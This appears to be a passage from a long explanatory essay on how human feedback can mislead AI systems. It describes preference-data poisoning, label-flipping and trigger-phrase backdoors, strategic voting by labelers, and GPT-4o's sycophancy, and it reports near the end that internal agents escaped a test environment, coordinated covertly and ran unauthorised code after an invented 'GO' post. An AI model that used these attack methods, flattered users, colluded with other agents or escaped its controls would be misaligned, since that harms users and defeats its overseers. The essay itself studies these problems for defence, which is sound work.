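| What the false votes favoured | Two-option questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
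| Invented animals | 51% to 65% | Rarely |
| False financial news | 80.7% | Rarely |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Scores on a short general-knowledge exam hardly moved, so a routine test of the model's abilities would have missed the change.

With two options, 51% or 53% is close to chance. In those cases, the votes removed the model's preference for the right answer without giving it a firm preference for the wrong one.

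The open-ended answers are a stronger reason for caution. When the researchers asked what a wag was, the model answered from what it already knew, even when 2,000 of 5,000 training items were false. The same happened with financial news. In a preliminary run with 5,000 false items out of 10,000, the falsehood appeared in only 16% of open-ended answers. Insecure code was much easier to promote. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model already knew how to write such code and only had to come to prefer it, whereas an invented animal contradicted what it knew.

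Preference training can make a model reliably repeat a new falsehood if the attacker has more control than an ordinary user. When Hillel and colleagues put the false answers directly into the training data, with ordinary questions as the prompts, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of two-option questions and stated it in 93% of open-ended answers. An ordinary user has to introduce the falsehood through odd requests, and what the model learns from those carries over poorly to plain questions.

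The training method also made a large difference. With direct preference optimization and the same data on invented animals, the falsehood appeared in 11% of two-option answers and 5% of open-ended ones. The 11% is much closer to the 5% starting point than to 51%, though Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to the earlier ones. They simulated all the votes and did not test any company's live feedback system, which might filter votes before training on them.

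### Why the number can matter more than the share

Hillel and colleagues tested whether honest feedback dilutes false votes by varying the amount of each separately. With 200 false items about financial news among 1,800 ordinary ones, the model chose the false news 80.7% of the time. With 100 false items among 10,000 ordinary ones, it still did so 73% of the time, although the false share had fallen from one in ten to about one in a hundred.

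In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern at a much larger scale, in a different kind of training. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 false documents into the training text. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

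The researchers then repeated the test on fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on example conversations. This time the hidden behaviour was complying with harmful requests when a trigger phrase appeared. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many false ones the attack needed.

Honest votes can outvote false ones only when both concern the same question. Suppose 100 false votes support a claim about wags, while 10,000 honest votes concern recipes, homework and holiday plans. The count on wags is 100 to 0, and more honest votes on other topics wouldn't change it. In the Bradley–Terry model, a unanimous count has no finite best-fitting gap, because log(100/0) is infinite. The gap grows for as long as training pushes it, so its final size depends largely on the number of pushes. To explain their own result, Hillel and colleagues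 similarly suggest that false votes all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback mostly pushes in unrelated directions and so cancels very little of that push.

A phrase that triggers gibberish is an extreme case, because no honest document contradicts it. Souly and colleagues studied training documents and example conversations, not ratings. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their hidden behaviours, and they did not test whether the behaviours would survive a commercial model's full training.

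On subjects that honest people vote about, the share of votes that are false should matter. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis by Nika and colleagues, in which the number of false comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. That attacker wants to control the model's behaviour as a whole, so can't avoid the subjects on which honest people have voted. Someone who wants to change what the model says about one obscure claim has a much easier task.

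### Choosing which votes to falsify

An annotator, or anyone else who can change stored votes, can make each change affect the trained model more by choosing which votes to change. Suppose a reward model scores answers only on their length. When developers fit it to a fixed set of comparisons, the votes affect the result only through one total, the sum of how much longer each winning answer was than the losing one. Flipping one vote between answers that differ by 100 words changes this total by 200, as does flipping ten votes between answers that differ by 10 words, so the two attacks produce the same reward model.

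Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, extend this reasoning to reward models with thousands of features. The votes then affect training only through one total per feature. If there are far more comparisons than features, many different sets of votes produce the same totals, and an attacker can look for the set that differs least from the honest votes. They show that this search is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve, and prove upper and lower bounds on the number of flips an attacker needs. For defenders, this means that a reward model with more features takes more flips to mislead, if the features stay fixed during training.

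They tested the idea on RankPoison, which they set to flip 5% of votes to make answers longer. Their method reduced the number of flips by 8% to 13% on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons, and by 20% to 30% on one of about 161,000. It did not reduce the number of flips on a small dataset with slightly fewer training comparisons than features.

Changing fewer votes sometimes weakened the attack. On the largest dataset, the original attack made one model's answers 55% longer, but the version that changed fewer votes made them only 27% longer. The theory assumes that the attacker can change fractions of a vote and knows how the reward model represents answers, so it describes a worst case for the defender that real attackers may not reach.

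Yang and colleagues ask when an attack is impossible. In the earlier example, a vote for A pushed the gap up by 0.05 and a vote for B pushed it down by 0.95, so changing one vote from A to B lowers the total push by 1. This change is the same whatever the current scores are. Yang and colleagues prove that, for direct preference optimization in a simplified class of models, each flipped vote likewise changes the training signal by a fixed amount. An attacker can therefore add up the effects of any set of flips in advance.

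The defender can do the same sum. Imagine a model that already behaves as the attacker wants, and let G be the strength with which honest data would pull it away from that behaviour. Each flipped vote can offset a pull of at most 2β, where β is a setting in the training method, so

number of flips needed ≥ G / 2β

Honest comparisons add to G only if they bear on the attacker's goal. This fits the results about both number and share. More data protects a model only if some of it concerns what the attacker wants to change.

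Flips can also partly cancel each other out. A hundred flips that all push the model in the same direction have a hundred times the effect of one, but only about ten times the effect if their directions are unrelated. Yang and colleagues use this to derive conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can reach its target. Their proofs don't cover full language models, and their experiments were small. In one, they flipped 7 of 50 votes, and both of their methods identified those 7 from the resulting change in the model.

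In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on about 102,000 comparisons between safer and less safe answers. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features people can interpret, to find 32 features related to safety. They used these features to rank the comparisons by how strongly each favoured safe behaviour. Flipping a small number of the highest-ranked comparisons greatly lowered a reward model's safety score but barely affected its score for ordinary chat. The ranking is also useful to defenders, because removing the lowest-ranked comparisons improved the safety score.

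### False data at more than one stage

A chatbot's two main training stages use example answers and then preferences, and developers may get these two sets of data from different people. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, tested what happens when both sets contain false data. They tried to make models answer harmful requests that contained a certain phrase and refuse the same requests without it.

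At first, putting false answers in 2% of the examples in which the model should refuse was enough to make it comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the phrase. Honest preference training then reduced that rate to nearly zero, so this second stage appeared to have repaired the damage.

But the behaviour returned when the preference data were false as well. Sanderson and colleagues compared several attacks on a 1.7-billion-parameter model that they trained with direct preference optimization. False example answers alone failed, even when they made up 4% of the refusal examples. Flipping 1.5% of the preference pairs while keeping the example answers honest succeeded 92.8% of the time. Changing 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs succeeded every time.

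The difference between 92.8% and 100% is fairly small. The percentages refer to different datasets, so the attacks did not use the same number of false items. The results with a separate reward model and reinforcement learning are more striking. Flipping 5% of the preference pairs or using false example answers had almost no effect alone, but combining them succeeded in the larger models, though not in the smallest.

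Sanderson and colleagues call this the single-attacker illusion because a developer who tests each stage separately will underestimate the danger. In these attacks, however, both sets of false data used the same trigger phrase. When the researchers gave each stage its own phrase, as two unconnected attackers would, the later stage had much more influence and the earlier one had little or none. The combined attack therefore seems to need some coordination between the people who corrupt the two datasets. A chatbot user who can only vote would need help from someone who supplies example answers.

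### Honest votes on doctored pictures

The attacks described so far use false preference data, in which the worse answer is marked as better. Duan and colleagues describe a way to mislead an image-generating model without anyone casting a false vote.

The attacker submits two pictures for annotators to compare. One has changes too slight for people to notice, but they make the reward model's image-processing network detect something that isn't there. The other picture looks worse. Honest annotators should prefer the better-looking picture, and the reward model then learns to reward the thing they couldn't see. The attacker must know which image-processing network the developer uses, but many developers use public ones.

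Duan and colleagues tested six goals, each linking an ordinary prompt word to a feature the attacker wanted in the picture. In one, the attacker wanted "CEO" to produce pictures of bald men. One reward model originally preferred the bald CEO in 49% of comparisons, and in 95% after training on data in which 2% of the pairs were the attacker's. Across the attacks on image generators trained with such preferences, the highest success rate was 96.88%.

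Reinforcement learning can greatly amplify the effect of a small bias in the reward model. The reward model stays the same while the image generator changes, so each round of training rewards the same error again. Duan and colleagues' attack also succeeded with direct preference optimization, which has no such loop, so the attack doesn't require the loop.

Longer training on the same data doesn't necessarily remove the effect of false ratings. *DPOison-VL* (2026) describes an attack on a model that answers questions about pictures. With 8% of the preference data poisoned, the attack still worked after five passes through the data, and the model's accuracy on ordinary questions stayed high.

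To stop Duan and colleagues' attack, developers would have to check where the pictures came from, or whether the reward model detects in them what people see. Looking for dishonest annotators wouldn't work, because the annotators are reporting their real preferences.

### Answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model without votes, using problems whose answers a program can check. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the known solution, and for a programming task, it runs the model's code against a set of tests.

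A common version of this method, group relative policy optimization, generates several answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model gives four answers and only one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong answer gets about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answer more probable and the wrong answers less probable.

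When a program checks the model's answers and sets the reward, users can't change that reward with false ratings. A user who wants the model to answer that 7 × 8 is 54 can give that answer a thousand thumbs up, and the program will still mark it wrong. Training doesn't use votes to infer what people want, so it needs no assumption about voters' motives.

The protection comes from the checking program, not from comparing answers in groups. Sanderson and colleagues call group relative policy optimization essentially immune to false preference data, but they mean the version in which a program checks the answers. Duan and colleagues trained image generators with a form of the same method, using a reward model that had learned from human preferences, and their attack worked.

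Attackers can still corrupt a model's training when a program checks its answers. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, planted a hidden harmful behaviour by adding about 200 corrupted problems to the training set, without changing the program that checked the answers. Ordinary users could try this against a company that collects problems from the public, but not against one that writes its own.

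A program can test whether code runs, but it can't check many other things people want from a chatbot, such as whether a condolence letter has the right tone or whether an explanation was clear to the person who asked for it. Developers still need people to judge these, and a false rating is hardest to recognise when there is no correct answer to compare it with.

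## What if users are strategic or careless, but not hostile?

Users can mislead a system without meaning harm. Some give false feedback to pull the result towards what they prefer, which is called strategic misreporting. Others complain, praise or click a button without intending to teach the system, but it treats these actions as teaching.

### Training the algorithm

Someone who enjoys a cheesy song might skip it so that Spotify doesn't play ten more like it. The skip wrongly suggests that they dislike the song, but correctly indicates that they don't want more like it.

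In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people behave this way. They built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657 of them over two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would now rely more on likes and dislikes, and another that it would rely more on listening time. They told a third group nothing about how it worked. In fact, the player chose every song at random, so differences between the groups came from what people believed about the algorithm.

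People in the likes group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the listening-time group. The third group fell roughly halfway between. The instructions about listening time did not mention likes, so that group must have worked out that likes mattered less. The researchers also told half of the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end. These people gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the others and moved through the songs faster, presumably to give more feedback.

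In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they did such things on real platforms. Some kept separate accounts for different moods, and some ignored things they liked so they wouldn't see too much of them.

Most of these people seem to have been trying to help the algorithm, which makes them pedagogic humans in Milli and Dragan's sense. But each taught it based on their own idea of how it worked, so a missing like could mean that a listener disliked the song or that they thought likes didn't count.

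*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models the interaction between a platform and a strategic user as a repeated game. The platform commits to a recommendation method, and the user then chooses how to respond to get the best long-run outcome for themselves. The platform updates its beliefs about the user by Bayes' rule. If the two want roughly the same thing, a strategic user can help the platform by giving it cues it would otherwise miss.

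Problems arise when the platform uses the data for something other than its current algorithm. Suppose a user likes an occasional cat video but never clicks on one, believing that a single click would fill the feed with cats. The platform concludes that the user doesn't like cat videos. That conclusion works well enough for the current algorithm. But a better algorithm that could show one cat video a day would learn from the same data to show none.

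A platform could switch to a signal that users don't know about, such as how fast they scroll, but this works only until they find out. Cen and colleagues suggest designing algorithms that give users no reason to strategise, for example by offering a choice of algorithms or a direct way to say what is wrong. This makes sense for a personal feed, where the user and the platform often want similar things. It is harder to apply to a model that many people share, because users' wants can conflict.

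### Exaggerating to win a vote

Suppose five people are deciding which of three answers, A, B or C, a chatbot should give. Three of them rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, A, C. Everyone votes on every pair. If they all vote honestly, A gets 8 votes, B gets 7 and C gets none. But if B's two supporters claim to prefer C to A, A drops to 6 votes and B wins with 7.

When people compare every pair of answers equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives the highest score to the answer with the most votes, so this trick also works on a reward model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews earlier work showing that preference training often amounts to this voting rule, called the Borda count, even when its designers did not mean to choose a voting rule. The paper lists resistance to strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

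Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked out how much damage such voting can do and what it would cost to prevent it. In their model, k people, called labelers, each compare n pairs of answers. Each labeler has a personal reward function, which is a weighted sum of an answer's features:

reward = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

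An honest labeler votes according to the Bradley–Terry formula with their true weights, while a strategic labeler votes as if they had different weights. The developer wants to maximise welfare, the average reward across all labelers, but each labeler cares only about how the final model behaves.

One labeler can gain a lot of influence by overstating a preference on a feature nobody cares about. In a version of their example with round numbers, four labelers care only about clarity, with a weight of 0.25 each, and a fifth cares only about chess, with a weight of 1. None of them cares about exclamation marks.

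| | Clarity | Chess | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 |

If everyone is honest, A's total reward is 4 × 0.25 × 0.99 = 0.99 and B's is 0.1, so the developer trains the model to give A. The fifth labeler would prefer B, but B contains so little chess that an honest vote would add little to its total. So this labeler votes as if only exclamation marks mattered, giving them a weight of 1. B's total then appears to be 0.995, and the developer trains the model to give B instead. The fifth labeler gains 0.1, and the other four lose 0.99 between them.

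A labeler can easily overstate a preference, because the Bradley–Terry model infers its strength from how consistently the labeler chooses. When two answers differ by one unit of clarity, a labeler with a weight of 0.25 picks the clearer one only 56% of the time. To claim a weight of 1 for exclamation marks, the fifth labeler has to pick the answer with more of them 73% of the time.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic labeler can make an existing training method choose an almost worthless answer in this way. This worst case depends on the other labelers having mild preferences. If the other four each gave clarity a weight of 1, answer A would total 3.96 and the fifth could not change the outcome.

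### The cost of guaranteed honesty

A method is strategyproof if every labeler does at least as well by voting honestly as by voting in any other way, whatever the others do. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win. With three options, you can sometimes help your favourite by lying about the other two, as B's supporters did.

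In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite each proved that a cleverer way of counting can't remove this temptation. If a rule turns people's rankings into a winner, can produce at least three different winners and always makes honesty the best policy, then it is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins. Gibbard later extended the result to rules that involve chance. To make honesty the best policy, these must be lotteries between dictatorships and rules that only ever choose between two fixed options, and the same is true for robots that learn from several people's demonstrations.

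Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the theorem to preference training by showing that any strategyproof training method contains a strategyproof voting rule. They imagine a single prompt with several possible answers, each with its own feature, so that labelers can rank the answers in any order. Each labeler values their first choice at 1, their second at just under 1, and the rest at almost 0. The method uses these preferences to select an answer, as a voting rule does. If honesty is always a labeler's best strategy in training, it is also the best strategy in the vote, so the theorem leaves only a few possible rules.

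Suppose there are five labelers and the method always follows the first one. In the worst case, that labeler's favourite answer is everyone else's last choice, and their second choice is everyone else's favourite. The method then picks an answer with a total welfare of about 1 when another answer would give almost 5. If the method instead only ever chooses between two fixed answers, the worst case is that nobody likes either, and total welfare is close to zero.

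A lottery does no better. The five labelers might each have a different favourite but share a second choice. Following a randomly picked labeler gives an answer worth about 1 in total, while the shared second choice is worth almost 5. A lottery that includes some two-answer rules could pick the shared second choice, but if there are many possible answers, at least one will almost never be picked, and in the worst case that one is the shared second choice.

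With k labelers, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, which is one fifth with five labelers. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because the proof holds even if the developer knows every labeler's reported preferences exactly.

This result limits what can be guaranteed, but it doesn't predict what will happen in practice. Following a random labeler works well when labelers mostly agree. The result also assumes that the developer doesn't pay people in a way that rewards honesty. Other researchers have proposed such payments, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider them often impractical.

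### The pessimistic median

To get around this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues accept a small incentive to lie and add an assumption about what the model can do. Their method, the pessimistic median, has five steps:

1. Fit a separate set of feature weights to each labeler's votes.
2. Draw a region around each set of weights that very probably contains the weights the labeler was voting by. More votes make the region smaller.
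3. For each feature, take the median weight across labelers. Because each labeler's weights could lie anywhere in their region, this gives a range of possible medians.
4. Score each way the model could behave by its *lowest* reward across that range. This is the pessimistic part, and it guards against errors caused by having too few votes.
5. Choose the behaviour with the best score.

The median removes the benefit of exaggeration. Suppose five labelers' weights on the length of an answer are −0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The median is 0.3 and the average is 0.28. If the last labeler claims a weight of 10, the average rises to 2.1 but the median stays at 0.3. That labeler can change the median only by reporting a number below 0.3, which moves it further from 0.9. In the earlier example, four of the five labelers give exclamation marks a weight of zero, so the median is zero and the fifth labeler's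 trick fails.

But a labeler might still gain by lying about one feature to influence another. This can't happen under the extra assumption, which is that the developer can set each feature of the model's behaviour independently, anywhere from its minimum to its maximum. The best model then maximises every feature with a positive median weight and minimises every feature with a negative one. Each feature becomes, more or less, a separate vote between two options, and votes between two options are strategyproof.

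The method is only approximately strategyproof because votes are noisy. The developer may get the sign of a median weight wrong, so a labeler can gain slightly by exaggerating to make sure the developer reads the sign of their own weight correctly. The most they can gain shrinks with the square root of the number of votes each labeler casts, so quadrupling the votes would halve it. The guarantee also requires each labeler's comparisons to cover every kind of behaviour the model might learn, because a false report could push the model toward any of them.

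These conditions are hard to meet with a language model. Features such as thoroughness and brevity can't both be at their maximum. The method also needs many votes from each person. Under the bound that Kleine Buening and colleagues prove, if the number of labelers doubles, each must cast about four times as many votes to control the estimation error. That might be practical for a few dozen paid contractors, but not for millions of chatbot users who each click a few times. The developer also has to know who cast which votes, since someone with three accounts would be counted three times in the median.

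The median has a drawback even when everyone is honest, because it doesn't reflect how strongly a minority feels. If 40% of labelers give a feature a weight of 1 and the rest give it zero, the average is 0.4 but the median is zero. The welfare guarantee depends on the median approaching the average as more labelers join, which won't happen when opinions are this lopsided.

### Waiting for the right answer

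Honesty is easier to encourage when the correct answer later becomes known. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers a navigation app that asks drivers which of two statements about traffic is correct. Each driver reports a probability, and the app trains its language model on a weighted average of the reports. Drivers who want more influence may overstate their confidence.

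The app gives every driver the same weight at first. When data from road sensors arrives later, the app adjusts each driver's weight according to how accurate their reports were. Hao and Duan prove that honest reporting is then each driver's best strategy, and that the app's regret, its total shortfall over T rounds, grows only in proportion to √T. Over 100 times as many rounds, the average shortfall per round therefore falls to about a tenth.

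Under the median, by contrast, the total shortfall grows in proportion to T, so the average shortfall never shrinks. The median gives no extra weight to the most accurate driver, even when everyone is honest.

The median does badly here and well for Kleine Buening and colleagues because the two problems differ. A road is either congested or not, so some drivers' reports are more accurate than others', and the app can learn whose. If labelers disagree about how long an answer should be, no sensor can be used to check who was right. Weighting people's feedback by their accuracy can therefore protect feedback about checkable facts, but developers need people's votes less for those.

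### Thumbs up for flattery

A vote can mislead a developer even when the voter is sincere. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. It believes that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with the update's other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting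 flattery.

A small change in the mixture can have a large effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.3 and 0.9. If the two signals count equally, the candid answer wins by 0.65 to 0.60. If the main signal's share drops from 50% to 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.64. Reinforcement learning then makes flattering answers more probable wherever they score higher overall.

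This didn't require anyone to misreport anything. Someone who gives a flattering answer a thumbs up may really have enjoyed it. The mistake is to treat that momentary enjoyment as a considered judgement that the answer was good.

OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. A small user trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, and these users seemed to like the update. Like the training signal, the trial counted immediate approval as success, so it could miss much the same problems. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the user data. It later called this decision "the wrong call" and said that it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when such data look good.

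The episode is good evidence that sincere ratings can push a model towards flattery, but it doesn't show how much of the change they caused. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past chats.

### What people mean by their feedback

Some users do intend to teach. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users, most of whom had given feedback. Thumbs were the most common kind, used by 76%, while 29% had written comments. The most common main reason for writing comments was to "contribute to AI development". But the researchers didn't ask why people clicked a thumb, and they sought out early adopters who gave feedback, so the survey can't show what most ratings mean.

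Chat logs contain far more feedback than people give through buttons, and little of it looks like deliberate teaching. Liu and colleagues labelled every message after the first in 34 random conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs. From the fifth turn on, 85 of 86 messages contained some feedback on the previous answer. People rarely praised the answer. They mostly pointed out mistakes, rephrased their request or asked for something that was missing, as people do when they still want an answer.

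Liu and colleagues used software to find prompts whose answers users had praised in WildChat and in a second collection, LMSYS. In both, these prompts were slightly more toxic than prompts chosen at random. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising the model for going along with improper requests. In LMSYS, some used praise to encourage the model to keep producing harmful material. A system that treats praise as a sign of a good answer would learn to produce more of this material.

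The difference in toxicity was small, and the software missed nearly two thirds of the feedback in a hand-labelled sample, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Results were also mixed when Liu and colleagues trained two models directly on the feedback, using Kahneman–Tversky optimization to reinforce answers that had drawn praise and suppress those that had drawn complaints. Mistral generally improved, but Vicuna barely changed on an easier benchmark and got worse on a harder one.

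The problem with complaints is that many apply to only one person. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan is giving useful feedback, but most people who ask for pasta don't want that change. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a language model to classify whether each piece of critical feedback in real chats should apply to everyone who asks the same question. It classified only 47.9% that way, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. So about half of these complaints would mislead a developer who trained a shared model on them, even though the users were honest.

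### Why developers keep using it

Don-Yehiya and colleagues nevertheless make a good case for learning from the other half. They took good answers to 500 hard questions, many about software or mathematics, and had a model write four faulty versions of each, every one with a different kind of planted error, such as swapping cause and effect. The same model and a smaller one then tried to improve the faulty answers, with or without simulated feedback from a user. They removed the planted error this often:

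| Feedback | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| "This is wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The two middle rows come from a smaller sample. The second row is the closest to a thumbs down, and even that little information helped. In 1,000 cases from real chats, feedback raised the share of answers that addressed the user's complaint from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

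Earlier studies may have missed this benefit because they used other models to judge the results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the cases where only the answer written with feedback fixed the problem, and had a strong model judge which answer was better. For the larger model's answers, the judge chose the corrected one in 54.6% of the cases with planted errors and only 34% of those from real chats. Feedback led to more changes of substance, but the judge tended to favour changes of style.

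The judge was also worse at recognizing corrected answers to problems that models struggled to fix without help. In a further test, the larger model judged the smaller one's answers. It chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the same error unaided, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that users therefore supply information that models lack and could not get by training on their own output.

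This could explain some of the disappointing results that Liu and colleagues reported, since they also used models as judges. Their judge preferred the answer written with feedback 19% of the time when it saw only the user's original request, and 48% of the time when it also saw the feedback. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only whether feedback helps a model revise an answer on the spot, though they expect the benefit to carry over to training.

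The figures from real chats are also much less reliable than those for planted errors. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the automatic check scored 0.81 against human judgements for planted errors but only 0.24 for real chats.

The feedback about planted errors was always true, because the model that planted each error also wrote the feedback. In the real chats, the check measured whether the new answer did what the user wanted, not whether the user was right. A model that gave in to a user's false correction could therefore count as improved.

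## How do claims and advice in a conversation steer a model that presumes good faith?

A user's false correction can change a chatbot's answer without any further training. A language model bases each word of its reply on everything in its context, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any web pages or files it has opened. If a user says the trains are on strike, the model plans a journey by bus. It does the same if the user has invented the strike, unless it checks the news.

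People show a system what they want through demonstrations and votes. In conversation, they also give it facts and reasons, which they can falsify too. A user can state something untrue or lie about why they are asking, and anyone whose words reach the model can offer self-serving advice. Lying to an assistant often just makes the liar's own answer worse. For example, a traveller who falsely tells it about a transport strike gets a slower route. Lying helps the liar when they want help that the model would refuse if it knew the reason, or when the model is working for somebody else.

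### What a question takes for granted

People also presume good faith when they talk to each other. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that listeners interpret what they hear by assuming the speaker is trying to be helpful. He called this the cooperative principle and divided it into four maxims: quantity (give as much information as the listener needs and no more), quality (say only what you have good reason to believe), relation (stick to what is relevant) and manner (be clear).

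Suppose you ask a housemate whether there is anything to eat, and they answer, "There's soup in the fridge." You infer that the soup is fit to eat, because otherwise they would have had no reason to mention it. If they know the soup is three weeks old, they have misled you without lying.

Listeners are just as generous about what a sentence takes for granted. The question "When did the museum stop charging for entry?" presupposes that the museum used to charge. One test for a presupposition is whether the sentence's denial still implies it. "The museum hasn't stopped charging" still implies that the museum charged before. Someone who knows nothing about the museum's prices will usually accept the presupposition without comment and try to answer the question. David Lewis, another philosopher, named this habit accommodation in 1979.

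Accommodation saves a lot of time, and it is reasonable when speakers are cooperative, because a cooperative speaker who expected an argument about the museum's prices would normally raise the subject openly. An uncooperative speaker can ask a question that assumes a doubtful claim, which the listener is less likely to examine than if it were stated openly.

*Psychomatics* (2024) argues that language models follow Grice's cooperative principle more strictly than people, who often break its maxims on purpose, for instance to be sarcastic. Models try to answer every question, including dangerous ones, until developers train them not to.

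In *Accommodation and epistemic vigilance*, Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026) use these ideas to explain why language models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. Epistemic vigilance means keeping track of how reliable a source is and what its motives are. On this account, models accommodate what users take for granted with too little vigilance. That could explain why a model might deny that a supplement cures a disease when asked directly, yet help a user who asks how much to take for the cure. The model has the relevant knowledge in both cases, but only the first question prompts the model to use it.

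OpenAI has more than once revised its guidance on questions that presuppose something false. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the company's first draft of rules for how its models should behave, including how to answer "So you know the Earth is flat?", where "know" presupposes that it is. The recommended answer rejects this by politely noting the scientific consensus that the Earth is roughly a sphere. If the user insists, the model is advised to reply that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. OpenAI marked outright disagreement at that point as worse, but asked for public feedback on this rule in particular.

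By October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) called for assistants to be willing to disagree with the user and to answer factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, based on evidence. OpenAI updated the document again in August 2026 to clarify how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to its *Model Release Notes*.

A model that challenged premises too readily would be tiresome. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 questions rest on a false premise, and a model challenges 90% of those but also mistakenly challenges 5% of the sound questions. About 50 of its 54 or so challenges would then go to people whose premises were sound.

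### Noticing a speaker's motives

Interpreting advice requires judging the person who gives it. Suppose a shopper thinks two phones are equally likely to be the better one. If an impartial shop assistant who picks the better phone nine times in ten recommends phone A, the chance that A is better rises from 50% to 90%. Now suppose the assistant earns a commission on A, and so recommends it every time it is better and eight times in ten when it is worse. By Bayes' rule, the same recommendation raises the chance only to 1 / (1 + 0.8), or about 56%. A shopper who doesn't account for the commission will be far too confident that A is better.

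People often make this kind of adjustment when they know about an incentive. For example, they find scientific research less credible after learning that a private company paid for it. They do much worse when they get no warning, as in the hidden-rectangle game.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models account for a speaker's motives in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* According to the summary by Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) in *Under the Influence*, models could adjust for a speaker's incentives as well as an ideal listener would in controlled tasks, but this became less reliable with more realistic material, such as the text of online advertisements. This may be because a short experimental scenario makes the incentive obvious, while a reader of an advertisement has to notice it among everything else on the page.

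Models may also judge people too favorably. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compares people's ratings of four motives in a scenario with ratings from Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models, each of which simulated 200 respondents per version of the scenario. As the title indicates, the models reported too little malice and too much virtue. This is only indirect evidence about trust, because a model could misjudge how people rate motives and still distrust users who warrant it.

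### Agents with a bad advisor

Robinson and colleagues examine what happens when a model acts on the advice it receives. They point to an incident in July 2026, when internal OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents shared plans on an improvised message board. One agent initially ruled out unauthorised harm to Hugging Face in its written reasoning. Then another agent posted "GO" with an invented six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the post as authorisation and ran the code.

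Robinson and colleagues gave six recent models three kinds of task, first alone and then with an advisor. In the web task, a model followed links to find a safe download of a pirated video game. It failed if it reached a site with a virus or ran out of moves. In the shopping task, it had to choose the best of four listings for the same item and avoid a scam. The researchers took the listings, including the scams, from Facebook Marketplace and Kijiji, a classified ads site. In the coding task, it chose one of four proposed changes to a program. One change fixed a security flaw, while the others only appeared to fix it or added new flaws, and the model couldn't run the code to check.

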